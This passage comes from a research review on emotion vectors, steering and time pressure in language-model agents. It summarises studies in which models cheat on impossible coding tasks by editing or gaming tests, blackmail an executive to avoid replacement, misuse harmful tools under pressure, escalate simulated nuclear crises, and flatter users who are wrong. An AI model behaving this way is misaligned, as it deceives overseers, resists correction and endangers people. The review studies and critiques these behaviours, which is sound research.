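d′ = 0.674 − (−0.353) = 1.03

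c = −½(0.674 − 0.353) = −0.16

The table adds Zhou's other conditions, with some of the counts worked out from the published rates.

| | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | +2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 |
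| Output threshold lowered | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| Correct descriptions supplied | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | +0.91 |

Fear therefore lowered the criterion a great deal without improving sensitivity. The random vector, which was the same length, moved the criterion less than a third as far. A happiness vector of the same strength raised the number of unsafe buildings flagged only from 10 to 11. When Zhou subtracted fear, the model stopped calling any building unsafe. (The d′ of −0.11 in that row comes from the small-sample correction, since nobody can measure the sensitivity of a model that always gives the same answer.)

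It is much less certain that fear made the model's perception worse. The random vector reduced d′ slightly more than fear did, so the loss may come from disturbing the model at all. The drop in d′ with fear would also have disappeared if the unsteered model had wrongly flagged just one building, because its d′ would then have been 1.03, the same as with fear. The criterion would still have started at +1.11, so its fall does not depend on one building.

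A simpler way to try for the same result is to have the model answer "unsafe" at a lower output probability. Zhou lowered this threshold until the model flagged 38 buildings, as many as with fear steering. It then caught 25 unsafe buildings and wrongly flagged 13 others, compared with 28 and 10 under steering. Zhou concludes that steering is the better method, but the difference is only three unsafe buildings caught and three false alarms. When given correct descriptions of the damage instead, the model caught fewer unsafe buildings (23) but raised no false alarms.

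With the added fear, the model caught 18 more unsafe buildings and gave 10 more needless warnings, which may be worthwhile if missing a dangerous building is worse than closing a sound one. But 57% of the buildings in this test were unsafe. If only 5% were, the same hit and false-alarm rates would produce about 14 needless warnings for each additional dangerous building caught. A fixed dose of fear can't adjust to the share of buildings that are unsafe, so engineers would have to choose the dose for the place where they use the model.

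Zhou also steered the two steps separately. Adding fear only while the model described the photographs produced 94% of the increase in unsafe buildings flagged. Adding it only while the model chose a grade had almost no effect, even though a threshold would seem to apply at that step. The severity of the descriptions does not fully explain the change in grades, because descriptions became more severe on average whether Zhou added or subtracted fear, while the grades moved in opposite directions. With fear added, the description gave the same type of construction as before for only 27 of the 65 buildings. These comparisons are rough, because about half of the descriptions did not follow the required format with or without fear, but they suggest that steering can change reported details that have nothing to do with danger.

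This is nearly the opposite of the result in the human experiment with faint stripes, where the threat of a shock slightly raised sensitivity and left the criterion unchanged.

The experiment used one small model, 65 buildings and no time limit, so it does not show whether fear helps when there is too little time to think. It also cannot fully separate fear from other unpleasant emotions. Zhou planned to compare fear with sadness, but every dose of sadness made the model call almost every picture sad. Zhou also added the same fear for every building, whether intact or collapsed, which is closer to incidental affect than to an alarm triggered by the building itself.

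### Desperation and calm in Claude

Unlike Zhou, the Anthropic researchers also tracked changes in emotion vectors without steering them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, reports that the "desperate" vector became active during a long coding session when Claude detected that it was using up its token budget, the amount of text it could process before it had to stop. The vector's activation also rose as Claude repeatedly failed at a programming task.

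Some of these programming tasks were impossible to complete honestly. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than any proper solution could. It identified a mathematical property that all the tests shared and wrote a shortcut that passed them but would not work in general. "Desperate" started low, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided when the shortcut passed. Adding "desperate" through steering increased cheating across a set of similar tasks and adding "calm" reduced it, which showed that the link was causal.

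In a second test, the model played an email assistant at an invented company and learned that another AI system would soon replace it. It also found a damaging secret about the executive in charge, which it could use as a threat. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the secret to threaten the executive in 22% of runs. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely does this.

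*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that, in the full study, steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of coercion from 22% to 72%, while steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to 0%. These figures show how much the vectors can change behaviour when researchers impose them, but not how often desperation causes misconduct in ordinary use.

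The coercion test also involved time pressure. The "desperate" representation was active as the model read anxious emails from other people, and again as it composed its own reply. Activation peaked as the model reasoned that only a few minutes remained.

Work on ideal decision-makers shows that an approaching deadline can make it right to act on weaker evidence. But desperation made the model more willing to take actions it would usually avoid, and neither a short deadline nor a small token budget makes those actions acceptable. In the programming task, the right response was to say that no honest solution could meet the requirement. Time pressure may therefore be especially dangerous when a forbidden shortcut is available.

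Other unpleasant emotions did not all have the same effect:

- Weakening "nervous" increased coercion, as if nervousness had been holding the model back.
- A moderate amount of "angry" also increased coercion. With a large amount, the model told the whole company the secret, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with.
- Weakening "calm" increased cheating, often with outbursts in capital letters.

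The result for nervousness is a reason not to treat fear as a single quantity. Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and tense, and both might count as "fear" in a simple measure of emotion, but nervousness seemed to restrain the model while desperation pushed it to act. An engineer who suppressed every negative emotion to make an agent safer could remove a useful restraint.

Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating as much as weakening the "calm" vector did, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A person who read only the text might have seen nothing wrong, which is why Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors.

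However, more calm is not always better. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions?* reports that activating Claude's representations of "happy", "loving" and "calm" led it to agree with users who were wrong. In an emergency, such a model might accept a mistaken instruction instead of warning the person who gave it.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study of Google's Gemma 3 12B, supports part of the result. The model chose coercion about two-thirds of the time in a similar situation, and steering it along a direction from "calm" to "desperate" could make coercion more or less frequent. The more obvious direction, which separated runs that ended in coercion from runs that did not, revealed the model's choice but was poor at controlling it.

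### Pleasantness, arousal and control

Desperation may raise misconduct, but in another experiment negative emotion made a model safer. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered the open model Qwen3-8B along three dimensions: pleasantness (valence), activation (arousal) and how much control a state involves (dominance). Each ran from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral.

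The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model the same task with different emotional labels, found the features that changed most, and adjusted them.

They then tested how often the model produced harmful, biased or invented answers when someone tried to elicit them. Moderately negative valence (−3) reduced this risk by 52.7% compared with the neutral setting, and moderately low arousal reduced it by 21.7%. High dominance reduced it by 68.3%, though partly because the model more often gave a generic refusal.

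Sun and colleagues tested whether a model would go along with a harmful request, while the Claude experiments tested what a model would do to escape its own predicament. A gloomier model may be more suspicious of the person making a request. A signal could plausibly make an agent better at refusing harmful requests but also more likely to act on its own bad ideas.

Sun and colleagues also built an agent that planned a task, judged the plan and carried it out. Its overall success rate was highest with slightly negative valence (16.0% above neutral), slightly high arousal (16.7%) and slightly high dominance (28.0%). More extreme settings did worse. With slightly negative valence, the agent also produced 33.2% more workable plans.

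Fear combines low valence (it is unpleasant), high arousal and low dominance (little sense of control), and these results do not clearly favour that combination. Low valence was best for both safety and success, high arousal was best for success but not for safety, and low dominance was best for neither. The researchers changed one dimension at a time, so nobody knows whether the effects would add up in a frightened agent.

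When the test on logic problems was repeated with randomly chosen features instead of emotional ones, performance varied 70.9% less. This suggests that the emotional features affected performance on these problems, but the safety and agent results lack the same check.

### Unstable effects in small models

Random vectors were a much bigger problem in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026). Lin, Du and colleagues steered more than 20 models, most with 4 billion parameters or fewer, in bargaining, auctions and other strategic games. They measured how far steering moved each choice, as a share of the possible range, and how much of that movement was in the direction that research on people predicts.

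The results for Qwen2.5-3B are typical:

| | Emotion vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, with written reasoning | 29.7% | 30.5% |
| Average shift, without written reasoning | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Net shift in the human direction, with written reasoning | 2.1% | −0.4% |

The emotion vectors changed choices substantially, but so did random vectors. Only the small net shift in the direction seen in humans is evidence of an effect specific to emotion. That shift disappeared or reversed in some games and was almost absent in the Gemma models. Lin and colleagues conclude that emotion is an unstable way to control such models.

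Their evidence about fear in particular is weak, because the fear vector may not have captured fear. When they steered the Qwen2.5 models with it one layer at a time and asked each model how it felt, "fear" was the leading answer for at most 7 of 88 layers, even at very high strengths. "Anger" was the leading answer for 20 layers at the lowest strength and 29 at the highest.

In 18 of 23 models, steering shifted choices more when the model wrote out its reasoning first. This finding is more worrying for anyone who hopes to pair a quick alarm with slower thought. Longer reasoning was associated with larger shifts and more emotional words. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias can grow as the model builds on text that the bias has already influenced. They also trained a simple program to flag suspicious reasoning and had the model reconsider, but this reduced Qwen2.5-3B's average shift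 only from 29.7% to 28.4%.

In these tests the researchers kept steering the model while it reasoned. A brief alarm might do less harm, since reasoning after it stopped could start to correct its effects. For reasoning to check an alarm, engineers would probably have to keep the alarm from influencing that reasoning, perhaps by using a separate model.

### Whether other models have the same emotion vectors

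Models other than Claude also have emotion vectors. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with the same 171 emotions in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main dimension along which the vectors differ correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Sofroniew and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.81 in Claude.

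Arousal was harder to find. In Claude, the second main dimension had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. In the two open models, the correlation never exceeded 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories, but it rose above 0.40 in both when Gemma had written them. The stories therefore affect which vectors researchers find.

This matters for fear because arousal is one of the main things that distinguish it from sadness. If the frightening stories or pictures are not more arousing than the sad ones, a vector labelled "fear" may mostly represent unpleasantness. Zhou's pictures had this problem, since people had rated the frightening ones as slightly less arousing than the sad ones.

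The models also differed in where they represent pleasantness. In Apertus the pattern emerged about halfway through the network and stayed strong, while in Gemma it peaked early and then faded. A vector taken from one layer may not work at another, and engineers would need to search for a suitable layer in each new model. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer either model, so their results show that the patterns exist but not that they affect behaviour.

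### The "pain axis"

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain distinct from fear in 25 open models from five families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. "Pain" includes humiliation, grief and repeated failure as well as bodily pain. The researchers took the average activity on sentences about pain and subtracted the average activity on five kinds of comparison sentence, including frightening and unpleasant ones.

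The resulting direction separated painful sentences from the others in every model, but its overlap with fear depends heavily on the baseline. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.12 with this method, which subtracts the frightening sentences and so removes much of what pain and fear have in common. It rose to 0.58 when the researchers used neutral sentences as the baseline for both pain and fear. Researchers who report that two emotion vectors are separate therefore need to say what they subtracted.

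The pain and fear directions also responded to different things. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations and scored each direction in standard deviations from its average over all of them. Pain averaged +0.43 when users insulted the model, repeatedly rejected its work or otherwise mistreated it, and −0.60 when the users themselves were suffering. Fear was higher when users were suffering (+0.38) than when they mistreated the model (+0.16), although threats to shut the model down raised it to +0.70.

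This makes fear the more promising of the two as an alarm for an agent meant to protect people. Arkin's objection to self-preservation applies only partly to fear, because the fear signal responds more to a user's trouble than to the model's own. But it also responds to shutdown threats, so it could still push an agent to protect itself.

In one task, versions of the model Qwen 2.5 could press a button that would delete a user's photographs, another model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or their own weights. They pressed such buttons in 0–5% of trials without steering, but in 51–94% when steered with pain, even when the button offered nothing in return. When the steered version with 32 billion parameters had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time.

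Tagliabue and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in harm avoidance rather than an attempt to escape pain. The same model answered factual questions about as accurately as before (69% with steering, 68.5% without), so general confusion does not explain it. Steering with fear vectors or random vectors of the same length led to far fewer harmful choices. The researchers had first trained the models not to deny having feelings, because they otherwise refused to engage with the task. The released versions might therefore behave differently.

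The result suggests that an ordinary competence test could miss a serious fault in a time-critical agent. The agent might still read its sensors and recall its instructions correctly after an internal signal had made it much more likely to choose harmful actions.

### Whether the emotion is the agent's own

A model that predicts text needs to represent emotions whether or not it has any. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that recognises anger will predict the customer's next sentence better. An "afraid" vector might therefore be only the model's concept of fear, which the model could have without feeling afraid.

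Goldenberg and Gross develop this objection. In their view, an emotion reorganises a person's thinking, much as Cosmides and Tooby argue, and fear also speeds up decisions about the threat and lasts long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. They argue that the Claude study found no such reorganisation. The network runs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token, and emotion vectors influence the output just as any other information in the text does. They add that human emotions don't have one consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept than a fear response.

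Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors in Claude mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current words. When Claude writes about a frightened character, the "afraid" vector tracks that character's fear and may return to representing Claude's own situation only when the story ends. The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that represents the model's mood, although the model can recover something similar from earlier parts of the text.

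Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that the steering experiments provide strong evidence that the vectors help cause behaviour, but do not show that the vectors coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, as emotions do in people.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to say that Claude was afraid of the overdose or felt desperate about its token budget. But it doesn't cast doubt on the change in behaviour. If a concept of desperation makes a model more likely to cheat, its users face the same risk whether the desperation belongs to the model, to a character it is playing or to nobody.

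Goldenberg and Gross also go further than the evidence in saying that the vectors do not change how a model processes information. Claude's network performs the same number of steps for each token, but what it attends to depends on its current activity, which a vector can alter. A model can also decide sooner by writing less before it acts. Sun and colleagues report that too much arousal tended to make Qwen3-8B end its reasoning early on logic, coding and mathematics problems. This resembles the faster decisions Goldenberg and Gross were looking for, although it came from steering rather than a real emergency.

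The more important problem for this report's question is that a model's representation of fear can become active when nothing is wrong. The "desperate" vector became more active when Claude read other people's anxious emails, and a story about a fire could presumably activate the "afraid" vector as a real fire would. Nobody has yet measured how often such a vector detects real danger and how often it gives a false alarm.

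Emotion vectors meet most of the conditions for an affect-like heuristic. The model learns them in training, computes them without writing extra text, and uses them across many kinds of situation. The remaining condition is that they change behaviour before slower reasoning finishes. Measurements taken before the reply show that the vectors are active early enough, and steering shows that they can change behaviour, but these findings come from separate experiments. To connect them, researchers would have to put a model in an emergency with a short deadline, let the activation of its "afraid" vector rise without steering, and compare its decisions with those of a copy in which they had blocked the rise.

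## How language models behave in emergencies and under deadlines

In tests of emergencies, language models underreact more often than they overreact. Most answered routine questions from users who were in danger or about to break a safety rule without warning them, and they rarely gave needless warnings. Telling a model to hurry usually shortens its answers without making them much worse. Deadlines and impossible tasks are more harmful because they lead some models to pursue the goal in their instructions by means they would otherwise avoid.

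### Three kinds of time pressure

A language model can be under time pressure in three ways. It may have only enough computing time to write a limited number of tokens before something happens. Its prompt may contain urgent wording, such as "hurry", without limiting how much it can write. Or its task may be impossible to finish properly before the deadline, however fast the model works.

Suppose an agent looks after a hospital's servers and produces 100 tokens a second. If the patient records will go offline in ten seconds, it has at most 1,000 tokens to think and act, even if nobody mentions the time. If a manager writes "hurry" about a fault that will do no harm before tomorrow, the agent has plenty of time. If a safe repair takes 20 minutes and the manager wants it done in five, thinking faster won't help, because the agent must either miss the deadline or skip a safety check.

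A quick alarm is most useful when an agent has little computing time. It could do harm when the task is impossible, since the agent should usually report the problem and stop. Researchers use the word "pressure" for both of these situations and for urgent wording, but many of their tests contain only urgent wording or an impossible task and don't limit the model's computing time.

### Solving algebra in an emergency

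Before an agent can respond quickly to an emergency, it has to notice that something matters more than its current task. *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by pairing requests for algebra help with descriptions of the user's situation.

The 150 prompts pair each of ten algebra problems with each of 15 situations, which span five levels of urgency. At the lowest level, the user might be in a noisy airport. At the fourth, the user might have a numb face or have taken 12 Tylenol PMs. At the highest, a cobra has bitten the user, a reactor alarm is sounding, or the user's parachute has failed. Each prompt then changes the subject with the word "Anyway" and asks for help with the algebra assignment.

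When users mentioned an emergency while asking for help with algebra, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, refused to do the algebra in nearly 80% of the most serious cases, often telling the user to call emergency services instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused more often as the urgency rose. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 nano almost never refused, and they solved more than 90% of the problems correctly even in the most serious cases. Qwen3-32B began one reply with "Okay, let's solve this polynomial" after the user mentioned a numb face and a smell of burnt toast, which is popularly thought to be a sign of a stroke.

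Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often took 10 to 15 seconds. At about 55 metres a second, a skydiver would fall more than 800 metres while waiting 15 seconds for an answer.

The measure of refusal is crude. Software checked each reply for a final answer inside a box, the usual format for maths problems, and counted any reply without one as a refusal. A model that solved the problem but left out the box would therefore seem to have refused, while one that urged the user to call an ambulance and then solved the problem would seem to have ignored the emergency. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini often gave both a warning and a solution. Lanzeray and colleagues object that such replies waste time and confuse the user, but this matters less if the warning comes first, because the user can read it while the model is still writing. A warning that arrives after 15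 seconds of hidden reasoning is a more serious failure, but the measure doesn't distinguish late warnings from early ones.

The test also contains few emergencies, with only three situations at each level, each repeated with ten problems, so Llama's high score shows how it reacted to a handful of messages. One of the graver situations is ambiguous, because a user whose jaw hurts after a long night of studying and energy drinks may be having a heart attack or may just be tired.

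Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that models ignored the emergencies because they were trained for correct answers, which almost never rewards leaving a solvable problem unsolved. This fits the behaviour of Qwen3-32B, which mostly kept solving problems even when instructed in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to put the user's safety first. But GPT-4.1 nano, which isn't a reasoning model, also ignored the emergencies, so training for long reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

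Whatever the cause, these models lacked a working interrupt of the kind Simon thought any system with urgent goals would need. They may still have represented the danger internally. In Claude, the "afraid" vector became more active as a user's dose of Tylenol rose, before the model had written anything. Lanzeray and colleagues did not examine their models' internal activity, so it isn't clear whether the models failed to register the emergency or registered it and carried on.

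### Knowing the time without using it

*Before You Continue* (2026) provides better evidence on this point, from 13 models, including several of the leading ones from summer 2026. In one conversation, a user is due to have a tooth removed under sedation at 11:30. The assistant has already explained that the user may drink clear fluids only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05, the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The model Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, even though the cutoff had passed 35 minutes earlier and drinking before sedation can be dangerous.

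The main test has 3,418 conversations built from 128 templates. Each contains a rule about time, such as a minimum gap between doses of a medicine, and a later question that doesn't mention the rule. The user is breaking the rule in some versions but not in others. On average, the models caught 30.5% of the violations, and 35.5% when the rule concerned medication, medical procedures or emergencies. They gave a warning in 1.95% of the conversations where the user wasn't breaking the rule.

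These rates can be used to calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). The results are approximate because the rates pool many kinds of rule.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.9% | 6.98% | 2.51 | +0.22 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.8% | 2.90% | 1.84 | +0.98 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 47.1% | 1.11% | 2.21 | +1.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.6% | 0.97% | 2.00 | +1.34 |
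| GPT-5 mini | 8.3% | 0.37% | 1.29 | +2.03 |
| Average of all 13 | 30.5% | 1.95% | 1.55 | +1.29 |

Nearly all the models required far too much evidence before warning anyone, at least if violations are often serious. Claude Opus 5 did much better than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only a small part of the gap came from being better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. If Gemini had kept its own ability to distinguish them but used Claude's threshold for warning, it would have caught about 81% of the violations, with a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

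When violations are rare, a model that warns more readily can add many needless warnings for each extra violation it catches. If ten of every 1,000 requests break a rule, moving from Gemini's rates to Claude's would catch about four more violations and add about 58 needless warnings, or roughly 15 for each extra catch. That trade is worthwhile for sedation but not for a pot of coffee. The actual number of needless warnings is probably lower, because in most of the test's safe conversations the user had only just complied with the rule.

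A well-calibrated alarm should go off more readily when the stakes are higher. The models caught 21.9% of violations that could do no harm, such as steeping cold-brew coffee for too long, 35.6% of those that could cause injury or illness, and 35.5% of those in the medical and emergency group. Detection didn't rise as the danger grew from moderate to severe, but the kinds of rule also differed between groups, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the stakes. In conversations that called for urgent action, the models gave a warning or asked about the timing only 33.4% of the time, though Claude Opus 5 did so 94.9% of the time.

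The models often missed violations because they did not connect the elapsed time to the request, even when they could calculate it. When asked directly how much time had passed, they answered correctly in 92.4% of cases. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, each model received both the direct question and the ordinary request. When a model answered the direct question correctly, it still missed the violation 62.1% of the time. Stating the elapsed time in the system prompt fixed fewer than half of the misses.

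The models caught 36.1% of violations when every message carried the time it was sent. They caught only 18.6% when they had to calculate the delay from the current time in the system prompt and the time of the earlier event in the conversation, which is closer to what ordinary chat products provide. Eight exchanges of small talk between the rule and the request reduced the catch rate from 19.2% to 12.9%. A quick alarm would need to keep a rule active through such distractions.

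The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because other language models graded the replies. A person who labelled a sample of the main set without seeing those grades agreed with them at only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers also selected inputs that separated the models well, so everyday failure rates could be quite different. But if the models were actually overcautious, grading errors could not produce a gap as wide as the one between 30.5% and 1.95%.

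### Telling a model to hurry

Urgent wording usually makes a model write less. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." With the added sentence, answers were about 10.6% shorter on common-sense questions and 8.4% shorter on school maths problems. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model on both sets.

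On graduate-level science questions, the answers were about 5.5% shorter and most models scored slightly higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may reduce unproductive digressions. This question set was much smaller and the gains varied widely, so the result is weak evidence that urgency improves hard reasoning.

The savings would make little difference in an emergency. On the science questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote an average of 6,847 tokens normally and 6,332 when the user was in a hurry. At 100 tokens a second, that shortens the wait from about 68 seconds to 63. The model responded to the user's wording, but it didn't switch to a different way of deciding, whereas Protos did switch and acted as soon as further computing stopped being worthwhile.

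Pressure can also change what models prefer, or at least what they report preferring. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The answers yield a rate of impatience, k, which shows how quickly a delayed reward loses value:

value today = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

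All the models were patient to begin with. When a new conversation included a sentence about being under pressure, the discount rate k rose 2.8-fold on average. When the same sentence came as a follow-up, after the model had answered the questions once, k rose 12.6-fold. For a model that starts with a k of 0.003, $55 in 117 days is worth about $41 today. A 2.8-fold rise in k reduces that value to about $28, and a 12.6-fold rise reduces it to about $10.

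Ozer and Nti attribute most of this effect to a conversational cue. The follow-up told the model to think of itself as under pressure and asked for honest answers to the same questions, which suggests the user expects different answers. A story about repeated failure and criticism that never used the word "pressure" raised k only 1.4-fold, and that rise disappeared when the researchers excluded answer sheets that gave the same letter throughout. None of the models had less time to answer or stood to gain any money.

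When an experiment applies pressure partway through a conversation, a change that looks like panic may come from the model predicting what the user wants. If an alarm responded to the text of a conversation, a user could also set it off by talking about pressure when nothing was urgent.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether urgent wording makes agents do harm. Thirty models received 108 workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as one to delete emails before a court could ask for them. The models had 21 office tools and received each request in five languages. In one condition, an extra sentence added urgency, such as a claim that a deadline in an hour left no time for the normal process.

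| System prompt | Harmful actions, no added pressure | Harmful actions, urgent wording |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests | 2.35% | 2.49% |
| Neutral | 12.27% | 14.03% |

Each figure covers about 16,200 requests, so urgency added roughly 23 harmful actions with the ethical prompt and 285 with the neutral one. The system prompt mattered much more. Across all conditions, the models took harmful actions in 2.76% of cases with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one. A false claim that the legal department had approved the request also had a larger effect than urgency, raising the rate with the neutral prompt to 15.10%. Models differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took no harmful action under any condition, while Qwen3-14B took harmful actions in 46% of cases.

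A single urgent sentence therefore seems to influence most models only weakly. The test can't show what happens when an agent has a real deadline and could lose something by missing it.

### A deadline in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, gave language models deadlines that decided who won simulated nuclear conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose from 30 options without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender, scored −95, to full strategic nuclear war, scored 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

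Nine games had no explicit deadline, and 12 had a time limit in the story. GPT-5.2 behaved like two different players:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median highest escalation | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (between a strategic nuclear threat and a final warning) |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

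In one game, the model held back for 18 turns while its position got worse. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as limited to military targets. It did so even though it had noted in its reasoning on turn 13 that time pressure could bias its assessments towards the worst case.

GPT-5.2 had enough time to think. The two players together wrote an average of about 2,400 words a turn, and a deadline on turn 20 doesn't limit how long a model thinks on turn 19. But the deadline made waiting less valuable. A player that cares only about winning will avoid a desperate gamble while it has a better chance of recovering later. On the last turn that chance is gone, and even a gamble that works one time in 20 is better than certain defeat. A player can reason this way without feeling fear or misjudging the danger. The fault is in its goal, which gives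 too little weight to what nuclear weapons do to people.

Payne acknowledges that the games don't isolate the effect of the deadline. The deadline games used different stories, and two of them concerned a feared first strike and the survival of a regime, which might provoke escalation with or without a time limit. The difference in wins could also be due to chance, since a split this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference. The escalation scores are stronger evidence, because GPT-5.2's peak score was at most 450 in every game without a deadline and at least 450 in every game with one. A better test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

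Deadlines affected the models differently. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, but it won all six games against other models without a deadline and only two of six with one. It lost partly because it failed to anticipate GPT-5.2. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide a real attack, but still predicted that it would hold back. The models had also noticed the timing rules without acting on them.

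Critics have objected that the game favoured escalation. To represent accidents, its rules occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, but never with a milder one. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars began this way, after it had chosen options scored at 725 and 950. A LessWrong post titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the study for counting these accidents in its totals as the model's own behaviour. The criticism is fair for full nuclear war, which only Gemini chose deliberately, and only once. But accidents don't explain GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950, which were already extreme.

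The players' objectives may matter more than the accidents. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes crisis games in which the players set their own agendas. Two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. In Payne's games, by contrast, every contest ended with a winner, and no model chose any of the eight options for concessions.

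Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Arkin argues nearly the opposite, that fear makes people more dangerous in war. Payne's games can't settle the matter because he did not add or remove anything like a fear signal. They do suggest that an alarm about losing and an alarm about killing people would push an agent in opposite directions. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is handing launch decisions to a chatbot, but that models already help shape the advice human strategists receive.

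### Tasks with no honest solution

In a second experiment, Ozer and Nti gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks that had no deadline but were impossible to complete as instructed. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but one test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as finished when all the tests passed.

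An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty test. Each model made 120 attempts.

| | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 of 120 |

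Pressure made less difference than the choice of model. In some runs the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, and in others it threatened to shut the agent down. For the five models in the original plan, pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76%, but the result was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for testing several hypotheses. A later analysis of the three of these models that cheated suggested that the two kinds of pressure had different effects. Repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%. Ozer and Nti found this difference only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. Activation of the "desperate" vector in Claude likewise rose with each failure at a programming task.

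One added sentence had a far larger effect than any of the pressure. It instructed the agents to put the specification ahead of a contradictory test, leave that test failing and report the conflict. No cheating was recorded in 280 further attempts across all seven models. Without the sentence, five of the models had cheated, in 88% of their matching attempts. For those five, the original problem was largely a choice between two conflicting instructions, and they chose the one that let them finish. Clearer instructions are an easy remedy, but people can't foresee every conflict, and the two Claude models hadn't cheated even without the added sentence.

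In 97% of the cases where the agent cheated, it noted in its written reasoning that the test contradicted the specification, and in 34% it called its own solution a hack, hardcoding or cheating. An alarm that only drew attention to the conflict would have added little, because the agent had almost always noticed it already.

The models' answers to hypothetical questions also did not predict what they would do. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had each rejected the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave them, including some that mentioned time pressure or an impossible task. A developer who relied on such questions would have approved both models.

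Pressure also increased misuse in PropensityBench, which gives agents access to harmful tools along with safer ones. Average misuse rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it. That average combines several kinds of pressure, so it doesn't show the effect of a deadline alone. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* found that agents justified breaking the rules in their reasoning. Similar justifications appeared in the coding experiment. DeepSeek, for instance, decided that the order not to edit the tests was meant for normal cases and that this case was special.

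This weakens the case for relying on slower reasoning to correct a quick alarm's mistakes. If the agent is reasoning toward the wrong goal, more time may only help it justify its mistake more convincingly. A fixed rule that stops the agent when no permitted action can finish the task would be more dependable, if the agent has an acceptable way to report failure.

### Thinking while the clock runs

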